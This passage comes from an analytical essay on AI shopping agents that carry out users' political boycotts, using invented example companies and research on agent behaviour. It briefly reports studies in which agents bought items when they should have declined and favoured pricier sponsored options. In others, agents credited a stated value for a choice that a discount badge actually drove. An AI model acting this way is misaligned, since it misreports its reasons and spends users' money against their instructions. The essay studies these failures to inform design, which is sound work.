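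Sources also differ in how they score companies that don't answer their surveys, and a user who chooses a source accepts its method. When a company stops answering, the Human Rights Campaign Foundation generally carries forward its old score unless public information suggests a change. Alliance Defending Freedom gives companies points for completing its survey, and some of its criteria depend on the answers, so a company that ignores the survey tends to score lower even if its policies are good. A company that has stopped answering surveys could therefore look acceptable to Nora, based on its answers from 2024, but bad to Paul.

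An agent could search the news for companies that no index covers and use a language model to judge the results. This would fill many of the gaps, but the press writes more about famous companies, and the model would again apply a threshold that nobody had written down. Users who trust two sources could ask the agent to exclude a company only if it fails on both. In the five-company example, with the threshold at 25, that rule excludes Alder and Cedar but not the two companies that fail on only one index. The rule makes wrongful exclusions rarer but misses some companies that should be excluded.

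For most users, the agent should probably keep unrated companies in the search, label them "no data", and offer a setting to exclude them. When Paul picks his source, the agent should also tell him that the source rates two of the 40 companies selling running shoes. He might then choose a different source or name the companies himself.

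## Applying the criteria to a purchase

Suppose Nora picks the first index and a threshold of 40, which puts Alder and Elm on her exclusion list. The list doesn't specify how much extra she would pay to avoid them, which company to buy from instead, or what the agent should do if nobody else sells what she needs. The agent also has to keep to the list while reading web pages that sellers designed to win the sale.

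### A ban or a penalty

The agent could treat the list as a ban and never buy from the companies on it. Or it could add a penalty of, say, 10% to their prices when it compares offers, and pay the real price if one of them still wins. Nora needs running shoes, a rain jacket and insoles, and the prices are invented:

| Item | Cheapest offer | Cheapest offer from a company not on the list | Bought under a ban | Bought under a 10% penalty |
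|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Alder, $80 | Cedar, $86 | Cedar, $86 | Cedar, $86 |
| Rain jacket | Alder, $120 | Fir, $150 | Fir, $150 | Alder, $120 |
| Insoles | Elm, $20 | None | Nothing | Elm, $20 |
| Total | $220 | | $236, without insoles | $226 |

With the penalty, Alder's shoes count as $88, so Cedar's are cheaper. Alder's jacket counts as $132, which is still less than Fir's. Nora spends only $6 more than she would without a boycott, but $140 of her money goes to companies she wanted to avoid. Under the ban, those companies get nothing, but she pays $36 extra for the shoes and jacket and gets no insoles.

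With a penalty of *r*, the agent replaces an excluded company's product, priced at *p*, only if a substitute costs less than

(1 + r) × p.

A 10% penalty therefore commits Nora to paying up to 10% more. The penalty would have to exceed 25% to move the jacket sale to Fir.

A penalty makes no sense for boycotters who won't buy from a company at any price. Someone who has given up Target for Lent hasn't agreed to go back whenever it is 10% cheaper. A penalty is more useful to boycotters with little choice, such as the 27% in the Ipsos survey who couldn't afford the alternatives, because it lets them boycott when doing so costs little.

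The choice also affects the two political sides differently if the companies they boycott charge different prices. If Birch's shoes cost $95, Paul's boycott of Birch costs him nothing, because the agent would have bought Alder's anyway. A penalty mainly lets cheap companies escape a boycott, so it weakens boycotts by whichever side objects to discounters.

"Avoid" ordinarily means "don't buy from", so a ban is the better default. When Nora sets up her boycott profile, the agent can ask how much extra she would pay to avoid a company, and check with her when a purchase would exceed that limit. Buying Alder's jacket without telling her would break her instruction, even if the price were sensible.

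### When every seller is on the list

Only Elm sells the insoles, so under a ban the agent has to come back without them. It could offer Nora a one-time exception, a wider search that includes second-hand goods, or the option to wait. But it first has to stop shopping, which models aren't very good at doing.

Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television for a customer who didn't mention every requirement at the start. A model had to discover the remaining requirements through conversation and decline to buy if no product met them all. The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model bought a product. When a model tried the same task three times, it passed all three only 34.2% of the time.

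Visa sells services for agentic shopping, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though no obvious interest in making agents look bad. The 54% figure covers every kind of failure, so it doesn't show how often a model bought something when nothing suitable was for sale. The tasks also didn't include boycotts. Still, an agent that tends to finish with a purchase is a poor fit for a user who would sometimes rather buy nothing.

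### Which company gets the sale instead

When the agent drops Alder's shoes, it has to choose among the remaining companies. Cedar is cheapest at $86, but its score of 30 isn't far below Nora's threshold. Fir scores 10 and charges $89. If the agent ranks by price, Nora's boycott rewards a company she only narrowly accepts. If it ranks by score, she pays $3 more to support a company she never asked to support. Ranking by price is closer to her instruction, and the agent can show her Fir's offer as well. (Across many users, a ranking rule like this could also send a lot of trade to one rival.)

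Agents may not consider enough alternatives for this to matter. Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu gave Muse and OpenAI's agent a credit card and the same 12 purchases to make, including toys, running gear and kitchen appliances. Muse considered only one brand in eight of the ten cases where none was specified, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. OpenAI's agent averaged fewer than two. If the only brand an agent considers is Alder, it has to start again after excluding that brand, and may take the first acceptable pair it finds. A developer can require the agent to find several acceptable offers before proposing one.

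### Whether agents act on stated values

The developer could put Nora's criterion in the agent's instructions and leave the rest to the model. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested how well this works with values in general. They used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that uses web pages. The agents attempted 14 tasks, such as buying milk, booking flights and renting a car, on copies of sites like Amazon and Airbnb. In each run, the agent acted for a user with one of six broad values (such as frugality or tradition), one of six specific preferences (such as vegan food or local businesses), or neither. About 24% of runs never reached the final page, which left 427 to analyse.

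The instructions did change what the agents bought. Agents given universalism (a concern for all people and for nature) as a value tended to choose organic products, and those given tradition looked for family-owned businesses. Runs with the same value also followed more similar steps than runs with different values, although the overlap was low in both cases (0.17 and 0.08, where 1 means identical).

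But the agents often used weak proxies for the user's values. One treated a brand's durability as a sign of universalism, and another argued that organic milk was innovative. Agents told that the user valued tradition sometimes said they would look for a long-established café, then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. In the shopping tasks, they tended to stop at the first product they could justify. Runs whose actions matched the stated value took about 1.8 more steps on average than runs that went against it, though this is only a correlation.

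Discount and best-seller badges shortened the search further. GPT-4o averaged 5.9 steps on value tasks without badges and 2.6 on those with them, and DeepSeek and Claude showed similar drops. Operator's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when Gebreegziabher and colleagues controlled for task type. Agents shopping for headphones for a frugal user picked the first pair with a discount badge even when a comparable pair without one was cheaper.

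All four systems date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may search more carefully. A boycott criterion also seems harder to act on than frugality, because a product page shows the price but not how the company treats transgender staff. For Nora, an agent looking for a proxy could accept a rainbow logo as evidence of that treatment. For Paul, it could skip a shop because of a "woman-owned" badge, even though the badge isn't evidence of how the shop hires.

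Agents follow explicit limits much better than general preferences. In the tests by Shimizu and colleagues, models almost never bought a product that cost 20% more than the user's stated limit. When the product was within the limit but a poor match for the user's taste, they bought it 89% of the time. People disagreed about what an agent should do in that case, and 29% of their answers allowed it to buy without asking the user. This suggests that "never buy from Alder or Elm" will work better than "Nora cares about transgender rights", although the experiment tested a price limit, not a list of companies.

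Written rules help only partly. When Shimizu and colleagues added a short card with each person's rules to the prompt, the models still made between 11% and 48% of the purchases that the person wouldn't have allowed without being asked first, down from between 39% and 87% without the card. A separate model that checked the product evidence before each purchase caught every case where the evidence was too weak, compared with 60% for the shopping model's own assessment.

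A developer can therefore enforce a ban outside the shopping model, using ordinary software that checks the seller and maker against the exclusion list and blocks the payment if either is on it. A badge can still influence the model, but the model can't spend Nora's money at Alder.

### Ratings, order and sales claims

A penalty is easier to outweigh than a ban, because the agent considers it alongside everything else on the page. Cherep, Ma and colleagues measured how strongly other features influence agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). They had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in a test shop, in more than 80,000 trials, and had 30 people make 50 such choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

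| Feature of the product | People | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed first | 4 | −35 to 89 |
| Higher customer rating | 5 | 3 to 81 |
| Lower price | 9 | −1 to 34 |
| A nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!" | 10 | −4 to 37 |

Only the nudge had a statistically significant effect on people. A higher rating affected most models far more than any feature affected people.

Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget". The priority stated in the description then determined the models' choices almost entirely. An agent told that Nora would "rather avoid" Alder might therefore exclude it completely, or might ignore that instruction and follow a different one. If she wants a 10% penalty, the developer should calculate it in software before giving the model the prices.

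A sales claim in a product description can outweigh even a correctly calculated penalty. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran 113,472 trials with seven models. They added a sales claim to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures how strongly the claim affects the model's choice. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, the increase was 1.6% for "Only a few left in stock", 12.9% for "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", and 19.8% for a recommendation by audio experts.

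Suppose Alder puts that last claim on its running shoes. With Nora's penalty they count as $88, about 2% more than Cedar's. If the shoes are otherwise equal and the claim is worth as much as it was for headphones, GPT-4o would choose Alder and her penalty would have no effect. The same claim was worth only 1.8% to Claude Sonnet, so it might choose Cedar. The developer's choice of model can therefore determine whether the boycott works.

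Rewording the task moved some of these percentages by up to 8 points, and Buecheler and colleagues trust the rankings more than the exact values. They also point out that a claim about customers contains information, so an agent that responds to it isn't necessarily irrational. Popularity may well be a reason to buy a shoe, but Nora set the penalty because of Alder's conduct, and she probably didn't expect one line of advertising to cancel it. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) similarly found that claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut models' accuracy in choosing products by 18.5% to 24.5%.

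The order of the offers has a less predictable effect. GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of trials in the study by Buecheler and colleagues, but when Cherep and colleagues matched products on rating, most models favoured the one they viewed second. Shuffling the offers, or comparing them in both orders, would stop either bias from consistently helping one company.

### Whether the errors favour one political side

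None of these experiments compared users with different politics, so nobody knows whether Nora or Paul would get worse service. A badge influences an agent the same way whoever the user is, but it can still affect users unequally. If Alder is a best-seller and Birch is not, a best-seller badge weakens Nora's penalty but not Paul's. The side that objects to popular, highly rated companies would have more trouble boycotting them, and that side could change from year to year.

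Models may also follow common preferences better than unusual ones. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, a review with no new experiments, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) cite evidence that models act less consistently on uncommon preferences. They ask whether agents shared by many people can serve minorities well. A model trained on more text about Nora's complaint than about Paul's may apply hers more reliably, though the reverse could be true for other topics.

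A ban enforced in software removes much of this risk because it works equally well for any company on a correct list. It doesn't help with the choice of substitute, because the model still makes that choice, and ratings and badges influence it.

### Shops that agents can't use

The agent can offer a substitute only from shops that allow its requests. Marketing Brew reports that in the Dentsu test of Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon, one retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests and another allowed only three of nearly 150. Dentsu didn't name either retailer. If a user has excluded one of the other two, the agent has only one shop left and can't compare prices.

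A retailer that blocks the agent can also reverse the result of a boycott. Suppose Cedar sells its $86 shoes only through such a retailer. The cheapest acceptable pair the agent can buy is now Fir's, at $89. With the 10% penalty, Alder's count as $88, so the agent buys from the company Nora wanted to avoid. Neither Nora nor the developer has changed her profile, and anyone can still buy Cedar's shoes through a web browser.

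Retailers have commercial reasons to block agents, such as protecting their advertising income, and developers have commercial reasons to sign up the shops that don't. Walmart has built a gateway for agents, which makes it easier for them to shop there than at a site that tries to block them. But Nora may well want to avoid Walmart because of its retreat from diversity policies, and she would then lose one of the shops where her agent works best. A developer that chooses partners only for their size passes the test of aim. But if most of those partners are on one side's exclusion lists, users on that side have fewer shops to choose from, and the developer should look for other partners.

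Paid placement creates a more direct conflict. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on booking flights when the platform had an interest in a sponsored option. Fifteen favoured the more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). An agent applying a boycott should remove excluded companies from advertisements as well as from ordinary results, and it should ignore payments when it chooses a substitute. Otherwise Fir could pay to be the substitute whenever Nora avoids Alder, and she would think the agent had found her the best acceptable shoe.

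### What the agent should record and show

Nora can't tell whether her boycott worked unless the agent shows her what it skipped. A short explanation next to the proposal would be enough for most purchases:

> I chose the Cedar running shoes for $86. I skipped the Alder pair at $80 because Alder scores 60 on the first index for weak protection of gay and transgender staff, and your limit is 40.

This shows her which company she avoided, why, and that avoiding it cost her $6. It also attributes the score to its source. With the wording "Skipped Alder because it mistreats transgender staff", the developer would be presenting a disputed rating as fact and making the accusation itself.

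The software that applies the exclusion list should record the facts when it skips a company, and the agent should base this explanation on that record rather than write it from memory after the purchase. The systems that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested sometimes attributed a choice to a value when a discount badge had more to do with it. An agent could likewise credit Nora's boycott for a choice it made on price. Shimizu and colleagues had their models fill in fixed fields, including whether evidence was missing or conflicting. Fields like these are easier to check than a paragraph of reasons.

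Gebreegziabher and colleagues recommend giving users access to every step, including the agent's plans, its stated reasoning and the tools it used. That is useful for investigating a mistake, but hardly anyone will read it to buy shoes. A detailed log can sit behind the short explanation. It should separate the different reasons why an offer didn't reach the user, because each one calls for a different response:

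| Why the user didn't get the offer | What the log should contain | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company is on the exclusion list | The criterion, score, threshold, source and date | Edit the criterion or question the score |
| The shop blocked the agent | The shop's name and when the agent tried it | Look there in person |
| Every seller was on the exclusion list | The offers, with prices | Allow an exception or go without |
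| The agent ranked another offer higher | Prices, ratings, any penalty and any payment to the developer | Change the ranking or choose the other offer |

If the agent buys from an excluded company because of a penalty or an exception, it should tell the user before it pays. Like the boycott profile, the log reveals a person's politics, so the developer should let Nora delete it. The developer also shouldn't pass her reasons on to the shops, since Alder doesn't need to know why she chose Cedar.

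## Estimating what happens when many agents share a list

When Nora's agent skips Alder, Alder loses the profit on one pair of shoes. If a million agents skip Alder on the same day, its managers will notice, and so will people who disagree with Nora about discrimination. **Correlated purchasing** means many agents buy from or avoid the same companies at the same time because they share a list, a model or a data source. It can make the choice of threshold important to a company even when that choice matters little to any one shopper.

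### Agreement among users and agreement the system adds

Shoppers' choices are correlated in ordinary boycotts too. The people who gave up Target for Lent acted together because a pastor asked them to and they agreed with him. A shared list can lead many users' agents to avoid the same companies even if the users never came to agree about those companies themselves.

In the shoe example, both indexes exclude Alder at a threshold of 40, but the first also excludes Elm and the second also excludes Fir. Suppose 1,000 users share Nora's criterion and, choosing for themselves, half would trust each index. Alder would lose all 1,000 as customers, and Elm and Fir would lose 500 each. If the developer instead uses the first index for everyone, Alder still loses 1,000, but Elm's loss doubles to 1,000 and Fir loses none.

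Agents can also share a model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked three models to choose from the same eight products in each of several categories, with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales. For those brands, the model works like an exclusion list that all its users share, although nobody wrote it.

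A shared default reaches more people than either, because it covers people who never thought about boycotts. In the earlier example, it covered 95 million of 100 million users.

People join an ordinary boycott over days or weeks, as they hear about it and make up their minds, but software can apply a new edition of an index to every profile overnight. Thresholds make the change more abrupt. If a company's score moves from 39 to 41, hardly anyone reading the index would change their opinion of the company, yet every agent with a threshold of 40 would stop buying from it. A new model can have a similar effect. Allouah and colleagues found that market shares in their test shop changed substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, which favoured the top row of the page where the preview had favoured the bottom. Reusens and colleagues list the risks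 of many agents updating at once as an open question.

### What research on hiring predicts

Most of the theory of **algorithmic monoculture**, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or data, is about employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

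Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a hiring algorithm can leave both of two competing firms worse off, even if it is more accurate than their own evaluators. Each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people on average if neither did. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on a ranking with the same mistakes that affected the first hire, whereas its own evaluators would assess the remaining candidates independently.

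The proof needs two conditions. One is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates that π puts first and second, and σ₁ is the value of the candidate that σ puts first. In words, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, even when another ranking disagrees about who should come first. The other condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival ranked less accurately.

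The loss from many agents sharing a list may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the equivalent loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there.

Overall welfare can hold up while a few people do very badly, however. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study applicants whom every employer rejects. They divide the share of people rejected everywhere by the share one would expect if each employer's rejections were unrelated to the others':

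H = (share rejected by all) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where each f is one employer's rejection rate. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Applied to a boycott, suppose three agents each wrongly exclude 2% of companies. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will wrongly exclude the same company in 0.0008% of cases. If they share a list, the figure is 2%, so H is 2,500.

In experiments on three standard datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. This is some reason to worry more about shared company data than about shared models, though none of the experiments involved shopping.

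Being rejected everywhere is worse than being rejected often. If one employer arbitrarily turns down everyone with purple shoelaces, those applicants can still find work elsewhere. If every employer uses the same software and it applies that rule, they can't. How serious an exclusion is depends on how complete it is and how much the person needs what they are shut out of.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms ranking at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants should get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. (Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so they might have got no interviews from human recruiters either.)

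When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, the result partly reversed. Applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the applicants it ranked highest had many offers to choose from.

### From job applicants to shoemakers

In a boycott, the agents are like the employers and the companies are like the applicants, so the risk that everyone rejects the same applicant readily applies to companies too. If an index scores a shoemaker wrongly, the shoemaker can lose every customer who relies on that index, because none of those customers' agents will treat it more favorably.

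Kleinberg and Raghavan's result mostly doesn't apply to shopping, because it depends on the first firm hiring a candidate whom other firms then can't hire. When Nora buys a pair of shoes from Cedar, other people can still buy the same model. The consolation in Kim and colleagues' simulation doesn't apply either, because it comes from successful applicants being able to choose between employers, and Cedar doesn't care which customers buy its shoes.

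More of the demand may go to the same substitute if there is no limit on how many buyers one seller can serve. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. In every experiment, the models concentrated their demand on a single carrier on the first day, because they had the same preferences before any carrier had a track record. Within days, that carrier's limited capacity pushed the excess demand to others. A shoemaker with a full warehouse has no such limit, so Alder's lost sales could keep going to Cedar.

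Most companies also have far less at stake than a job applicant does. Alder keeps the customers who shop in person, use another agent or don't mind its policies. A tiny business that sells mainly through agents is closer to the applicant's position.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Competition between developers would reduce the risk if their models made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A developer that switches to a rival's better model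 may therefore reduce its agent's mistakes without making them more independent of other agents' mistakes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between agents' mistakes on true-or-false-style questions. It was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Preference tuning seems to be one cause. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.47 before tuning to 0.75 after. The comparison between different models used only small models, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, on which shared mistakes are especially likely.

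*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher average error correlation, 0.77, between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human figure comes from other research. Forecasters' errors can also correlate strongly just because the same outcomes surprised them all. If every forecaster had answered 50% to every question, their errors would have correlated perfectly without any shared bias.

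Jo (2026) objects more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that calling agreement excessive requires a baseline for how much agreement there ought to be, and that the judgment also depends on which models and questions one compares. This makes overlapping boycotts hard to judge. If two agents both exclude Alder, they may share a blind spot, or Alder may have weak protections. An outsider would have to check the company's record and what the users meant before calling the overlap a fault.

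None of these experiments asked models to judge companies, so the correlation for a boycott criterion could be lower or higher. But if two agents apply the same list in software, as a reliable ban requires, they make the same mistakes, so the correlation is 1.

### One wrong entry and a million agents

We can calculate how correlation between agents' mistakes affects a company. Suppose N agents apply the same criterion, and each has a probability *e* of wrongly excluding Fir. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent *i* makes that mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of each Xᵢ is e(1 − e). If the mistakes of every pair of agents have correlation *r*, the covariance for each pair is r × e(1 − e).

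The share of agents that wrongly exclude Fir is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by N. That sum has N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so

Var(share) = [N × e(1 − e) + N(N − 1) × r × e(1 − e)] / N²

= e(1 − e) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r].

When *r* is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows because the mistakes average out, but when *r* is above 0, some variance remains however large N is. The table uses an error rate of 2% and a million agents. The last column shows how many independent agents would produce the same variance, calculated as N / [1 + (N − 1)r], the formula Begin and colleagues use for forecasters.

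| Correlation between mistakes | Average share wrongly excluding Fir | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.014 percentage points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 7.7 percentage points | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2% | 14 percentage points | 1 |

The average is the same in every row. With independent mistakes, about 20,000 agents wrongly exclude Fir, give or take a few hundred. With one shared list, Fir has a 98% chance of losing no customers and a 2% chance of losing all one million. Across 1,000 companies, each would lose about 2% of these customers if mistakes were independent, while about 20 companies would lose all of them if the agents shared a list.

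A company could absorb the small loss, whereas the large one might change which shoemakers survive. But a mistake in a shared list is easier to correct, because somebody at Fir will notice that a million customers have gone and can find the entry responsible. If 20,000 agents each made a separate mistake, Fir would have no single error to correct.

Accuracy can matter more than diversity. Suppose a developer can use one carefully checked list with an error rate of 1%, or let several models judge companies on the spot, with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.4 between their errors. The standard deviation of the share of agents that misjudge a company is about 10 percentage points with the shared list and 14 with the mixture, so the list produces fewer errors on average and its results vary less.

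The formula assumes that every agent has the same error rate and every pair the same correlation, but real agents would cluster by the list they use. If a million agents divide evenly among four lists with unrelated mistakes, two agents picked at random share a list a quarter of the time, so *r* is about 0.25 and the standard deviation falls from 14 points to 7. If the four lists' mistakes correlate at 0.4, *r* is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 and the standard deviation is 10.4 points. Adding lists reduces the standard deviation less when their publishers read the same news reports and send companies similar surveys.

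### How much demand is exposed

A million agents may still account for only a small part of a company's sales. A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

exposed demand = agents' share of sales × share of agent users with the criterion × share of those users on one list.

If agents handled 10% of sales, 20% of their users had Nora's criterion, and 80% of those users relied on the same index, the index would affect 1.6% of demand. Realtid, citing Bain, reports that agents currently handle only 0.4% of online sales. At that level, the index would affect 0.064% of online demand and a smaller share of all retail sales.

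| Case | Agents' share | Share with the criterion | Share on one list | Exposed demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at their current share | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 0.064% |
| Agents at 10% of sales | 10% | 20% | 80% | 1.6% |
| The criterion becomes the default | 10% | 95% | 80% | 7.6% |
| An online shoemaker whose customers mostly resemble Nora | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |

Apart from Bain's 0.4%, these shares are invented. For a shoemaker with typical customers and $100 million in annual online sales, the first row amounts to $64,000 of those sales and the second to $1.6 million. A company is unlikely to change its policies over $64,000.

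Exposed demand is also larger than the loss the list causes. Some of the affected users would have boycotted the company anyway, and those who chose a price penalty instead of a ban will sometimes still buy from it. But the first row leaves out the many purchases that agents influence and a person completes. Bain forecasts that agents will influence up to a quarter of online sales in the United States in 2030. At that level, the second and third shares in the table would expose 4% of demand to one list.

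The two lower rows show effects that averages hide. A developer that turns a criterion into a default exposes almost five times as much demand as one that leaves it to users. A list that barely affects a national chain could also ruin a small business whose customers mostly share the same politics. An ordinary boycott could do this too, but the business would usually hear about it.

### Ad blockers as a precedent

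Ad blockers already work this way. People install them individually, for their own reasons, and can change what they block. Yet Adblock Plus, AdBlock and uBlock Origin, which are separate products, all normally start with the same list, EasyList, switched on. It contains tens of thousands of rules for recognising advertisements. Volunteers maintain it, and the ad blockers download new versions automatically every few days.

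A bad rule in EasyList can therefore hide part of a harmless website from people who use different ad blockers and have never heard of the list. Corrections reach them the same way. In 2017 Admiral, a company that helps publishers respond to ad blocking, made a copyright complaint that got one of its domains removed from EasyList, which changed what several competing products blocked.

The products still differ in their defaults. Since 2011, Adblock Plus has let through advertisements classed as unobtrusive unless the user turns this off. Some large companies pay to take part, and the arrangement has been worth a lot of money. uBlock Origin has no such exemption. So developers that share a list can still choose to apply it differently.

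Boycott lists would probably be harder to keep accurate than EasyList. When an ad blocker breaks a page, the user can often see that a button is missing and report it, but Nora doesn't see that a shoe is missing. EasyList is also public, and anyone can test a rule by loading the page. A shoemaker may not be able to see a commercial index, and nobody can test a claim about the company's hiring in a browser. On the other hand, a single list suits most people who block advertisements because they want roughly the same thing, while Nora and Paul would not accept a single list of companies that discriminate.

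### What simulated markets add

The calculations above hold companies' behaviour fixed, but a company on a list will respond. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six competing sellers. Half the customers got an assistant, which could help them avoid some of the fees hidden in the contract. Across 30 simulated markets, assistants with the power to act saved their users $13.70 per rental day when the sellers couldn't react, but only $8.70 when the sellers could adjust prices and fees.

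In the simulation, customers without assistants spent only about $0.40 more when other customers saved money, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A simpler model had predicted an increase of $3.60. The simulated increase was smaller partly because sellers often cut the fees for everybody. Huang and Xiao tested neither boycotts nor shared lists, and their simulated customers read the small print far more often than real ones do, but a company's response to a boycott could also affect people who took no part in it. If Alder adopts written protections for transgender staff to get off Nora's list, they will apply to all its employees, and Paul will be buying from a company that changed its policy to satisfy Nora's side.

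Companies could also respond by exploiting the agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a shopping platform and its sellers, each using a learning program to increase its own profit. The simulated shopping agents followed a formula fitted to real models' choices. Without communicating, the platform and sellers learned to jointly exploit the agents' biases, such as a tendency to buy whatever is at the top of the page. The effect disappeared only when the agents had no biases. When thousands of shoppers rely on the same agent, a trick that works on one works on all of them, so companies have more reason to develop one. In a boycott, the most damaging trick might be planting evidence that gets a rival on the list.

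The freight simulation also suggests a drawback to the advice that agents should consider more offers. Showing the models more carriers raised average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43, on a scale where higher numbers mean fewer carriers get the work. This is probably because agents with the same tastes can all choose the same favourite only if they all see it. A shopping agent that searches more thoroughly might find Nora a better shoe but also send more of the market to one shoemaker. Telling the models how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by 0.15 and doubled the shippers' gains, but shoppers seldom have a comparable reason to spread their purchases among sellers.

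### When only one side shares a list

The amount of sharing may differ between political sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 users have Nora's criterion, 200,000 have Paul's, and each user avoids two companies. Nora's side relies on one well-known index, so its users all avoid the same two companies, and each company loses 200,000 potential customers. Paul's side has no comparable index, so its users name companies themselves. If their boycotts are spread evenly over 20 companies, each company loses 20,000 potential customers.

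The two groups are the same size and equally determined, but Nora's puts ten times as much pressure on each company it avoids. A developer that offers the best available index for every cause could produce this result without intending it. Judged by its effect, the setting favours Nora's side. But Paul's side is better protected against mistakes, because no single wrong entry can misdirect all its boycotts.

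Developers can reduce the agreement that their systems add. They can spread an update over several weeks, starting with a random group of users, so that a company has time to challenge a wrong score before it reaches everyone. The cost is that some users' boycotts will be out of date for a while. They can also exclude a company only when two sources agree. If each source has a 2% error rate and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong about the same company is 0.04%. If the mistakes correlate at 0.4, it is

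0.02² + 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.8%.

That is still less than half the original rate. But the rule needs two decent sources for each cause, and Paul's may not have even one. If the developer applies the rule only where two exist, Nora's list will contain fewer mistakes than Paul's. If it applies the rule to everyone, Paul may have no list.

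## Deciding who answers for the combined effect

When a company loses many customers because of a boycott setting, no one is clearly responsible for the loss. Each user has withheld one purchase, and the developer can say that it only followed instructions. How much this matters depends on how much damage boycotts do, and many do less than their publicity suggests.

### What boycotts have done to sales

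In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to show support. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used consumers' purchase records to measure the net effect. The boycott got most of the posts and press coverage, but sales rose by 22%, according to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* The increase was gone within three weeks.

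Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. First-time buyers made up 16.9% of sales, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), but they didn't keep buying. SciTechDaily reports that the boycott had a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks. Latino consumers, who are Goya's core customers and tend to vote Democratic, did not significantly cut their purchases. Some of the increase may not have been political. Bomgardner explains in *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* that publicity can act like advertising, because people buy a brand whose name they have just heard.

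Bud Light did much worse. In April 2023 the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales were down 28% over the next three months, with larger losses in Republican counties. There was no rush to buy extra Bud Light in response, which Axios attributes to the chief executive's statement about the controversy. Liberals were also annoyed that the company hadn't supported Mulvaney.

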